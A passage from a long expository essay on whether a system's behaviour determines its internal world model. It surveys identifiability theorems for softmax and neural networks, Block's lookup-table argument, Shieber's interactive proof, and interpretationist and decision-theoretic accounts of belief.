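log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f(x)·g₀(y).

The vector g₀(y) is the displaced unembedding. The theorem requires a diversity condition: some M tokens must have linearly independent displaced unembeddings, so that none is a combination of the others, and some M inputs must have linearly independent embeddings after one subtracts the embedding of a reference input. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* states the result, which builds on earlier work by Roeder, Khemakhem and others. The proof has four steps:

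1. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the M independent displaced unembeddings. The log-odds of those tokens are the entries of Lᵀf(x).
2. If a second model, with embedding f′ and matrix L′ for the same tokens, always gives the same probabilities, it has the same log-odds. So Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every x.
3. L is invertible, so f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same matrix for every input.
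4. The first model's embeddings span all M dimensions. A could not produce them from f′ if it collapsed any dimension, so A is invertible.

The displaced unembeddings transform by the inverse transpose of A, g₀(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹g₀′(y), so every inner product stays the same. The diversity condition is easy to meet in practice. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but embeddings with only around a thousand dimensions.

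For an example with M = 2, let the first model's displaced unembeddings be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second model's be (2, 0) and (0, 1). The two models treat three inputs as follows:

| Input | Embedding in the first model | Embedding in the second model | Log-odds in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 and −1 |
| x₂ | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 and 1 |
| x₃ | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 and −1 |

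On x₁, both models give the two tokens probabilities of about 84 and 4 per cent, and the reference token about 11 per cent. The matrix A doubles the first coordinate. In the first model x₁ is equally far from x₂ and x₃, but in the second it is twice as far from x₂ as from x₃. The angle between the embeddings of x₁ and x₂ is about 53 degrees in the first model and 90 degrees in the second. A researcher who used such distances to infer which inputs a model treats as similar would be relying on something the outputs do not determine.

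Any quantity that can be read linearly from the first model can still be read linearly from the second. If a weighted sum w·f(x) gives the number of pieces on a chessboard, for example, then (Aᵀw)·f′(x) gives the same number. Equal differences are also preserved, so if the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen" in one model, it does in the other. But A can mix the coordinates in any invertible way, so the outputs don't determine what a single coordinate stands for, and the theorem doesn't establish what any direction represents.

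The exact log-odds of M suitable tokens equal the embedding up to an invertible matrix, so a tester with only black-box access could reconstruct the last layer's geometry to that extent. The result requires the models' outputs to be exactly equal, and its conclusion can fail when they are only nearly equal.

The theorem compares two models but does not show whether either one represents the world correctly. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement between models from correctness. They call representations statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces the same ones, up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if they also match the hidden factors that generated the data.

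Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, attempt the step to hidden factors. They assume that discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate text, and that the next token depends on the preceding text only through those concepts. If the text and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts, and some regularity conditions hold, then

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b.

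The bracket lists the log-probability of each combination of concept values, given the text. Liu and colleagues use this relation to explain why linear probes so often find concepts in language models. But the matrix A has a column for every combination, and twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. An embedding with a few thousand dimensions cannot preserve a million independent log-probabilities, so recovering concepts from it requires further assumptions about how the concepts combine. The assumptions about how people produce text would also need support from outside the model.

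### Recovering the weights of a whole network

The softmax theorem treats everything before the last layer as a single unknown function, but in older work researchers tried to recover every weight. Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one hidden layer of units that apply tanh, an S-shaped function, to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias. He proved in 1992 that if such a network has no more units than its function requires, the function determines its weights up to reordering the units and reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it. Reversing these signs leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

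Charles Fefferman extended this to networks of any depth in 1994. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) lists his conditions. Every weight and bias must be nonzero, and no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value. The ratio of two weights leading out of the same unit must not be a fraction with a denominator below a certain limit. Networks with randomly chosen weights meet these conditions with probability 1. For such networks, the function determines even the number of layers and the number of units in each. To prove this, Fefferman extended the function to complex numbers and recovered the architecture from the pattern of its singularities, the points where the extended function is undefined.

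An observer who relies on Fefferman's theorem must know that the network is a fully connected tanh network, but doesn't need to know its size. Vlačić and Bölcskei object that the theorem's conditions exclude many practical networks, in which some biases are zero or some connections are missing. They look for the weakest condition that could work, and find that any such theorem must at least forbid clones, which are two units in a layer that share the same incoming weights and bias. Clones have the same activation, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. For example, outgoing weights of 3 and 2 have the same effect as 100 and −95.

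For some activation functions, a ban on clones isn't enough. Let ρ leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raise lower numbers to 0 and cut higher ones to 1. Then

ρ(x) − ½ρ(2x) − ½ρ(2x − 1) = 0

for every x. Three different units can thus cancel exactly, and from this identity Vlačić and Bölcskei build infinitely many different networks without clones that all output zero. Yet they also prove that there are activation functions as close to ρ as one likes for which a ban on clones is sufficient. Whether the function determines the weights can therefore depend on differences in the activation function that are too small for any real test to detect.

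Most modern networks use ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), or a smooth relative of it. ReLU units allow the same rescaling as the two-weight network w₂w₁x, with positive factors only, but that is not the only freedom. Let x be a robot's position along a corridor in metres, and compare two networks with two hidden units each:

- P(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)
- Q(x) = 1 + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1)

P and Q both output 1 while the robot is between 0 and 1 metre, and their output rises by 1 for every metre the robot moves outside that stretch. The graph of this output bends in two places, which requires at least two hidden units, so both networks are as small as possible. But when the robot is at 0.3 metres, P's hidden units have the values 0.3 and 0.7, while Q's are both zero. Only P's hidden layer encodes the robot's exact position within the stretch. No reordering or rescaling of the hidden units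 turns one network into the other, so a uniqueness theorem for ReLU networks needs further conditions to exclude cases like this.

These theorems assume that the whole function is known, which for a real-valued input means knowing infinitely many outputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that finitely many are sometimes enough. If the architecture is known, has q parameters and uses a smooth activation function of the right type, such as tanh, the exact outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the whole function. No finite number is enough for ReLU, because three hidden units can produce a bump narrow enough to fit between the tested inputs.

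Access to the activations greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. For almost all networks with tanh or a similar invertible activation function, Sarangi and colleagues recover the weights themselves using slightly more inputs than the widest layer has units. For each layer in turn, they invert the activation function and solve a set of linear equations. For a network with a thousand input units and ten layers of a thousand units, this takes 1,001 inputs, while the guarantee for outputs alone requires about 20 million.

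### Earlier layers

If a language model has world models, they may well be in its middle layers, which the softmax theorem does not cover. Nelson and colleagues extended identifiability to these layers for networks whose final outputs are identifiable. Here f denotes the part of the network up to the layer of interest, and g denotes the part after it.

Suppose first that g preserves all distances, so that two activations are as far apart as the outputs they lead to. If a second network has the same outputs and its later layers also preserve distances, the activations for any two inputs must be equally far apart in both networks. The two sets of activations can then differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. Angles and distances are therefore identifiable, which is more than the softmax theorem provides.

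Real layers distort distances. If they stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, Nelson and colleagues prove that the two sets of activations agree, after a suitable rotation, reflection and shift, to within

ε = c√(2L + L²),

where c does not depend on the network or on L. A distortion of 1 per cent gives an error of 0.14c, 10 per cent gives 0.46c, and a factor of two gives 1.7c. The guarantee thus weakens quickly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is difficult to measure, but they point out that several common training techniques tend to keep it low.

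Outputs cannot show that the distortion is low. An engineer could insert a step that warps the middle layer's activations in any reversible way and have the next step undo the warp. The outputs would stay the same, while the distances in the middle layer could become almost anything. To apply this theorem, a tester needs evidence about the later layers from the weights or from how the network was trained.

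### Systems with surplus states

Take any system and attach a component that reads the inputs, computes something from them and sends nothing to the output. The behaviour doesn't change, so no theorem about behaviour alone can rule such a component out. The uniqueness theorems exclude it by assumption:

| System | Assumption that excludes a surplus | Example of a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Finite machine | As few states as possible | The six-state machine's record of whether the number is even |
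| Linear system | As few state variables as possible | A variable that the inputs change but no output uses |
| Predictive machine | No two states with the same future probabilities | The position in a four-step cycle, when the output probabilities repeat every two steps |
| Softmax predictor | Diversity, and embeddings of equal dimension | An extra embedding coordinate that is zero in every displaced unembedding |
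| tanh network | No clones and no zero weights | A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero |
| Earlier layer | Later layers that roughly preserve distances | A direction in the activations that the later layers ignore |

Shalizi and Crutchfield justify choosing the smallest machine by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate account. That principle helps a scientist describe a process economically, but it gives no evidence about how a particular system was built. They also note that one could elaborate a machine's internal states indefinitely without changing the process it generates. Training may discourage useless components, for instance by penalising large weights, but it doesn't guarantee that none remain. Assuming a minimal network for convenience would repeat the mistake that Koopmans and Reiersøl warned economists against.

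Some of the results hold without minimality as lower limits. Every deterministic machine that reports on divisibility by three must distinguish the three remainders, and every perfect predictor that works from the past must distinguish the causal states. Similarly, if one softmax model meets the diversity condition, step 3 of the softmax theorem's proof works for any other softmax model with the same outputs, even one whose embedding has more dimensions. The smaller embedding is then a linear readout of the larger one, whatever else the larger one contains. *All or None* (2024) develops the general case, without the diversity condition or equal dimensions, by using a looser definition of equivalence. This doesn't carry over to hidden layers in general. In the corridor networks, P's hidden layer encodes the position between 0 and 1 metre, which cannot be recovered from Q's.

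A defender of this position can reply that a surplus hardly matters, because information that makes no difference to any output on any input is never acted on and forms no part of the system's subjective model. This reply is fair if the system is fixed and the record of its behaviour is complete. It fails if someone retrains the system or replaces its output rule, because the surplus could then come into use, as it could in the four-state counting machine. The reply is also weaker when the record covers only a stated set of inputs, because information that doesn't affect the outputs on those inputs may affect the outputs on others.

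## The view that behaviour leaves the inner workings open

A surplus state is added to a mechanism that already produces the behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined replacing the whole mechanism with a store of ready-made replies. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In the strongest version of the definition he could construct, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes. Block instead defended a doctrine he called psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on "the character of the internal information processing that produces it".

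### A machine that looks up its replies

The argument has five steps:

1. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour.
2. A large team could therefore, in principle, consider every remark a judge might make at every point and write down one sensible reply. Block suggests that they write whatever his Aunt Bertha would have said.
3. A machine that stores the replies as a branching tree, and follows the branch that matches the judge's typing, will respond sensibly to anything the judge types in that hour.
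4. This machine only matches and retrieves. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.
5. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.

Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent being could have eyes that record a fixed grid of black and white dots. A robot with such eyes could have a finite number of possible experiences over an hour, and a tree could list an action for each.

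A delivery robot with such a tree would deliver parcels as well as one with a map. It would still be consistent with the theorem about minimal machines, because histories that require different future behaviour lead to different places in the tree. But the tree has a separate place for every history, and nothing requires it to group together the many histories that bring the robot to the same door. Reading the robot's location from its place in the tree could be as hard as working it out from the raw camera record. In that case the robot would have no learned world model under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

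Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as humans do, although their minds work as if an engineer had made different design choices. For example, one machine might draw inferences directly from English sentences, using complicated rules, while another might first translate each sentence into a logical language, which takes extra work but simplifies the rules. Block would call the Martians intelligent, because he doesn't treat every difference in processing as a defect. They are a harder problem for a tester than the table is, because they really do reason, but the tester would still be wrong to assume that they represent things as humans do.

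The fourth step is open to challenge. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody has to write the replies by hand. If scientists had a computer model of a mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table, and anyone who credited the original program with mental states should also credit the table, which is an optimised version of that program. This is a serious objection to Block's verdict on intelligence, but a weaker one for world models, because a map could have been used to choose every entry even if the finished table doesn't contain it.

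McDermott also notes that the table would have to store the timing of each character. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so instant answers to both would expose the machine. Response times are part of the behaviour, so a tester who records only the words misses some of the evidence.

### Conceivable machines and buildable ones

Block knew his machine would be enormous. He cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, not physically possible. A definition of intelligence must hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable exception refutes it.

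If "certify" means to give a logical guarantee, a conceivable lookup table is enough to show that behaviour can't certify which world model a system holds. But someone testing a real system usually wants strong evidence about that system, and then the only rival explanations that matter are mechanisms that would fit inside it.

### The reply from size

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different inputs of 20 tokens. A language model with a trillion parameters, storing one table entry per parameter, could cover every input of two tokens (2.5 billion entries) but not every input of three (125 trillion). It therefore cannot be a complete lookup table for inputs of 20 tokens.

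Most of those 10⁹⁴ inputs are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. Twenty tokens make roughly 15 words, so there are about 2⁷⁵ plausible inputs of that length, or 4 × 10²². A table of these would still have almost 40 billion entries per parameter.

However, a table that covers only the questions a tester actually asks could be tiny. A million stored answers would fit on a phone. The reply from size therefore also needs a reason to believe that the system would have done well on the questions nobody asked. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, provides one. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a questioner uses random questions to become as confident of a claim as she likes, short of certainty. Shieber's version goes as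 follows:

1. Draw k test conversations at random from all the possible ones. Suppose the system handles at least 75 per cent of them well. If it could really handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance of such a good result would be below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.
2. Conclude that the system can handle more than half of the possible conversations. To do this from memory, it would need a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.
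3. Find the length at which the table would no longer fit. Shieber generously allows a universe that can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. The limit is then the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 670 bits, which is 140 words of English or less than a minute of speech.

The required length of the test depends little on how much information the universe can hold. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would need about 800 words, which is still less than five minutes of talk. Building the table from infinitely divisible matter, as Block proposed, would not help either, because according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold.

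For an AI system of known size, the same method gives a much shorter test. A trillion 16-bit parameters hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, whose base-2 logarithm is about 44. A table of replies would therefore need more bits than the model for inputs longer than about nine words.

The test results show how much the system can do, and the storage bound shows that a table covering all of it would not fit. Together they are evidence that the system computes its answers from something more compact. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) reports that other writers go further. They argue that to explain how a compact, efficient program could pass the Turing Test, we would have to suppose that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse a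 criterion of sentience based on it, under which two programs with identical behaviour could differ in sentience because one was exponentially larger. The claim about representations is plausible, but it is an inference to the best explanation and doesn't specify which representations the program has.

Shieber's argument also requires that the questions be unpredictable, since a builder who knows them can prepare the answers, and that the system have no outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes part in two Turing Tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other. It stores almost nothing, but it converses like a human because it relays a human's messages. Similarly, if a language model has web access, its parameter count does not limit what it can look up.

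Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle, because a small chance of error always remains and the storage limit comes from physics rather than logic.

### Compact mechanisms

Block had already considered amending the definition of intelligence to exclude exponentially large machines, an idea he got from Dennett. He answered that anyone who adopts this amendment has conceded his main point, because a limit on size is a condition on the internals. He also proposed compact machines that he thought were arguably unintelligent. One is a robot whose computer works out what you would do by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It uses the same equations for a year as for an hour, so it doesn't need to be exponentially large. Block later told Shieber that his own claim about such simulators went too far. They are also weak examples for the question about world models, because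 an accurate simulation of a brain would include any world model the brain contained.

Collections of partial rules are a more realistic possibility. Block describes ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It searched each message for ranked keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" would trigger one of its stock replies about fathers. It fooled people for short periods although it had no model of families or fear. In a single building, a robot might find the lift from anywhere using a few dozen rules such as "turn left on leaving an odd-numbered room". If the rules covered every case, its deliveries would look the same as those of a robot with a floor plan. Researchers have found signs of such collections of rules inside some trained networks.

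### Two procedures for one task

Even two systems that both compute the answer systematically can hold different information on the way to it. Suppose boxes A, B and C stand on a shelf in that order. The instruction L swaps the left and middle boxes, and R swaps the middle and right boxes. A system receives a whole list of instructions and reports only the final order. One procedure carries out the swaps one at a time. Another combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, works out what each pair does to any three boxes, and then combines the pairs. For the list LRLL they proceed like this:

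| Step | One swap at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAC | LR moves the left box to the right end and shifts the others left |
| 2 | BCA | LL changes nothing |
| 3 | CBA | LRLL therefore has the same effect as LR |
| 4 | BCA | Applied to ABC, this gives BCA |

The two procedures give the same result for every list, because the grouping of the swaps never affects it. But only the first encodes CBA, the order of the boxes after three swaps, and only the second encodes that the last two swaps cancel out. So only the first procedure keeps track of the shelf as it changes.

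This is consistent with the theorem that the minimal machine is unique. The theorem constrains what a machine must carry forward when it reads one symbol at a time, but not the intermediate steps of a system that takes in the whole list at once, as a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) does.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied which procedure transformers learn for tasks of this kind. They considered four candidates: the two above, a method that needs the same number of layers however long the list is, and a method that starts with parity. The parity method first works out whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which eliminates half the possible orders. Four swaps, for example, leave only ABC, BCA and CAB. The method then combines groups to work out which of the remaining orders is correct.

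Li, Guo and Andreas found that models of various sizes, architectures and kinds of pretraining learned either the grouping method or the parity method. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Which method a model learned was largely a matter of chance. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained probes on the activations and replaced activations from one input with those from another, though they also examined the models' errors.

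Those errors matter because the two methods are equivalent only when a network carries them out perfectly. The parity method seemed hard for the networks to implement robustly, and the choice of method sometimes made a large difference to accuracy on long lists. Knowing a network's architecture can also rule out a procedure, much as knowing its size rules out a table. In the step-by-step method that Li, Guo and Andreas describe, each layer adds one action, so a 12-layer model that correctly handled lists of 100 swaps in a single pass could not be using it. Grouping, by contrast, would need only about seven rounds.

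Block's position establishes that a system's algorithm can't be deduced from its outputs, even from a complete record of them. It doesn't establish that any particular model lacks a world model, or that all the mechanisms that fit the outputs are equally likely. Training made two of the four procedures common and left no sign of the others. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly holds that success on unfamiliar inputs makes a lookup table highly implausible but doesn't necessarily show that a model has representations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes Block's machine as the null hypothesis about language models and concludes that rejecting it depends on studying how they learn and what happens inside them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) judges that findings about the models' internals have made the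 comparison with Block's machine increasingly untenable, but warns against reducing what the models do to any single type of mechanism.

### When two models count as the same

Glukhov (2026), in *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, argues that neither behaviour nor internal structure is enough to identify a trained model. Tests can prove that two models differ, but not that they agree on every input. Two models can also differ in structure yet compute the same function, because reordering the hidden units or rotating the embedding space leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 1,000 units alone has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orderings.

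Glukhov doesn't want people to stop comparing or regulating models. He proposes that anyone who calls two models "the same" should state the standard:

- For sameness of behaviour, the region of inputs and the size of the differences that they will tolerate.
- For sameness of structure, a rule that picks one representative from each family of equivalent weights, such as a fixed ordering of the units.
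- For sameness of origin, the conditions under which two training runs count as producing one system.

If engineers compress a model by rounding its weights, the result might then count as the same model as the original by the first standard but not by the second. This has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act requires the "identification and traceability" of AI systems.

The argument about structure only partly undermines claims about world models, because reordering and rotation leave the encoded information intact. The two shelf procedures still differ under any relabelling, since only one of them encodes the shelf after every swap. A useful standard for world models would therefore count systems as equivalent if they differ only in the order of their units, but would distinguish between the two procedures. Without such a standard, a tester who has established what one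 version of a model represents can't justify extending the finding to the next version, even if both give the same answers on every test.

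## The view that behaviour is what having a world model consists in

In the dispute over Block's machine, a world model is taken to be part of a system's inner workings, and behaviour is at best good evidence of it. Interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind, holds instead that a system believes something if the best interpretation of the system describes it as believing that thing. For example, suppose a delivery robot takes the stairs, and the best way to make sense of this is that it wants to deliver its parcels and believes the lift is broken. On this view, the robot does believe the lift is broken. Its subjective model is the set of beliefs about its surroundings that the best interpretation attributes to it. On the simplest version of the view, no hidden fact inside the robot could show that interpretation to be wrong.

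Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and David Lewis each developed a version, and they disagree about which facts an interpretation has to fit.

### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. For Dennett, a believer is a system whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and extensively, and it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation says it believes. His summary, *Precis of the intentional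 stance* (1988), adds that this is so "whatever its innards".

The definition does not make everything a believer, because Dennett excludes objects whose supposed beliefs give us no new predictive power. His example is interpreting a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This interpretation correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could already predict that without it.

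One objection to that answer is that people are believers only to observers who know too little physics. Dennett replies with a story about a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. The Martian and a human overhear a woman on the phone with someone who will be home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up some wine. Both predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way, while the human needs only the phone call. The human relies on a pattern that would hold even if countless physical details were different. Dennett holds that this pattern is objectively there, and that a Martian who missed it would have missed something real.

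Internal structure matters to Dennett indirectly. A thermostat's beliefs have very little content, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. As an engineer adds eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, the device will work in fewer other settings, until only one interpretation is practically possible. These additions also make its internals far more complicated. But Dennett does not conclude that each belief must have its own component. He expects some version of that hypothesis to prove correct for human brains, though he insists that predicting people successfully from their beliefs doesn't establish it. By his standard, a robot could believe that the lift is broken even if no part of it stored that fact.

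Dennett also says that if two interpretations predict a system about equally well, and better than any others, there is no fact about which is right. He thinks radically different interpretations are a negligible problem in practice for human beings, the most complex systems of this kind that we know. They are more likely to fit an AI system with a narrow range of behaviour.

### Davidson on surroundings and history

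Davidson describes an interpreter who tries to work out simultaneously what someone believes, wants and means, and who can do so only by treating the person as largely rational. In essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004), he considers whether this method could work for a computer. He finds the Turing Test inadequate because the judge sees only typed words. To tell what the words are about, the judge would also have to see how the machine responds to the things around it.

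Even that may not be enough, because what a system means or thinks may also depend on its history. Davidson describes a person who learned the word "dog" from "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs. This person's word applies to cogs, so they are mistaken when they see a dog and say "That's a dog". A computer with sensors and a programmed rule for producing the same sentence may mean nothing by it, because it has never learned anything from dogs. In Davidson's most extreme case, lightning happens to turn a rotten log into a physical duplicate of him. The duplicate seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson denies that it has thoughts, because it has no history of dealing with the things it appears to think about.

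He is much less demanding about what a thinker is made of, and says that reconstituted orange juice would do if it performed the same way. He also doesn't expect the program to settle whether something thinks, because a program specifies operations on symbols and not what the symbols stand for. He will attribute a belief only to something that has a great many others. For example, a computer that reports the time of a flight from Turin to London doesn't know when the flight leaves unless it knows what a flight is.

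So for Davidson, input-output behaviour is insufficient because it leaves out the system's surroundings and past. A tester who followed him would ask for training records before asking for the weights. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions the whole approach, arguing that Davidson starts from a view of the mind that nothing he says about interpretation supports.

### Lewis and the facts inside Karl

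Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing yet about his mind. These facts include the charge of each particle in his body and what would happen if things were different. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, and isn't proposing a practical method for finding this out.

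He lists six constraints on the answer, two of which mostly determine Karl's beliefs and desires. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that each action has the highest expected utility of those open to him. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, including the errors we would have made. The other four mainly connect these attitudes to his language. For instance, what he is disposed to say should normally reflect his beliefs.

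Lewis therefore recognises inner facts that Dennett's definition leaves out. For Lewis, two Karls must have the same beliefs if they are physically identical, but not if they merely behave identically. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* summarises Lewis's wider theory of mind, in which a belief is whichever inner state has the causal role that common sense gives to that belief. The role consists of what typically produces the belief and what actions the belief typically produces in combination with desires. A robot that works from a giant table of responses might have no such state, even if Dennett's strategy predicted its behaviour perfectly.

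The two philosophers also treat ties between interpretations differently. Lewis accepts some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits all the constraints and several compromises are possible, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But if someone proved that two different sets of beliefs and desires both fitted perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He offers this as a credo, without argument.

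### Deriving beliefs from choices

Decision theory provides a mathematical version of the interpreter's task. A choice usually depends on two unknowns, how likely the agent thinks each outcome is and how much the agent wants it. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed in the 1920s how to find both from preferences alone:

1. Take two prizes, a holiday and a book, and suppose that the agent prefers the holiday. Find a proposition N whose truth doesn't matter to the agent, such that the agent is indifferent between "holiday if N, book if not" and "book if N, holiday if not". The agent must think N as likely as not.
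2. Set the value of the holiday at 100 and the book at 0. A prize that the agent likes exactly as much as an even gamble between them has a value of 50. Further even gambles give the values in between.
3. Offer the agent the holiday if it rains and the book if it doesn't. If the agent likes this gamble exactly as much as a sure prize worth 30, the agent's degree of belief in rain is 0.3.

As Davidson says, the method depends on the pattern of many choices, since no single choice reveals a degree of belief. It also assumes, in the third step, that the agent values the holiday equally whether or not it rains.

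The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known general result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage describes an act f by the outcome f(s) that it would produce in each possible state of the world s. His axioms require, among other things, that the agent can rank all acts consistently, and that states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to how the agent ranks them. The agent must also rank the prizes in the same order in every state, and must prefer to bet on the same event whatever the prize. Savage proved that if the preferences satisfy the full set of axioms, there are a probability p and a utility u such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility,

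Σ p(s) u(f(s)).

For infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum. The probability is unique, and the utility is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

"Unique" here means unique among descriptions in which a prize has the same value in every state. The formula uses u(f(s)), which depends only on the prize, rather than u(f(s), s), which also depends on the state. The axioms don't establish that the agent actually values prizes this way.

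### The trade-off between belief and value

Two agents can bet on tomorrow's weather with quite different ideas of how likely it is to rain:

| | Chance of rain | Value of the prize in rain | Value in dry weather | Chance × value, rain | Chance × value, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second agent | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both agents are indifferent between a bet on rain and a bet on dry weather. If the same multiples apply to every prize, the second agent's expected utility for any bet is one and a half times the first agent's, so they rank all bets identically. The second agent therefore satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and his theorem attributes to it a probability of 0.5 for rain, twice the probability it actually holds.

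The same method works for any probability between 0 and 1. An agent who thought the chance of rain was only 1 per cent would also bet like the first agent if the prize were worth 50 in rain and about 0.505 in dry weather. Betting behaviour fixes only the product of probability and value for each outcome, and many pairs of probability and value give the same product.

In a 1971 letter to Savage, the game theorist Robert Aumann gave a realistic example of this difficulty. A man's beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. He would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks the two bets are equally likely to win, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage replied that one could keep the theory by imagining prizes that are equally valuable in every state, even if one had to suppose that the wife dies and yet returns to her husband in good health. Such prizes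 preserve the mathematics, but no actual choice could reveal how the man ranks them.

Describing the prizes more carefully doesn't always help, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between getting a dollar only in the first case and getting a dollar only in the second. If dollars have a constant value, the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. If yen have a constant value, the agent is indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 in the second, and so must think the first twice as likely. The same preferences therefore give the first case a probability of 1/2 or 2/3, depending on which currency the observer treats as constant in value.

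Lewis and Davidson both relied on a different theory, by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that it has a similar gap. One of their examples concerns Karla, who considers two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. Suppose a proposition that is certain to be true has a value of 0. The following interpretations could then fit the same preferences:

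| Proposition | Chance and value, first interpretation | Chance and value, second interpretation | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| London snow and success | 0.40 and 1.00 | 0.60 and 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Copenhagen snow and success | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.55 and 0.18 | 0.10 |

The second interpretation multiplies every proposition's probability by 1 + U/2, where U is its value in the first interpretation, and divides its value by the same factor. If no value is as low as −2, the new numbers still obey the laws of probability and leave Karla's ranking of propositions unchanged. But she thinks the Copenhagen proposition more likely under the first interpretation and less likely under the second, so her ranking doesn't settle even which proposition she is more confident in.

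### Goals and planning errors

These examples assume that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs and goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent by a reward R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. An observer who sees the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

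Too many pairs fit. Suppose a robot leaves a parcel out in the rain. It might want dry parcels and plan badly, or want wet parcels and plan well. More generally, three pairs will explain any policy at all:

- a perfect planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the robot does
- a perfectly perverse planner, which always minimises its reward, with a penalty for doing exactly what the robot does
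- a planner that ignores its reward and follows the policy anyway, with a reward of zero everywhere.

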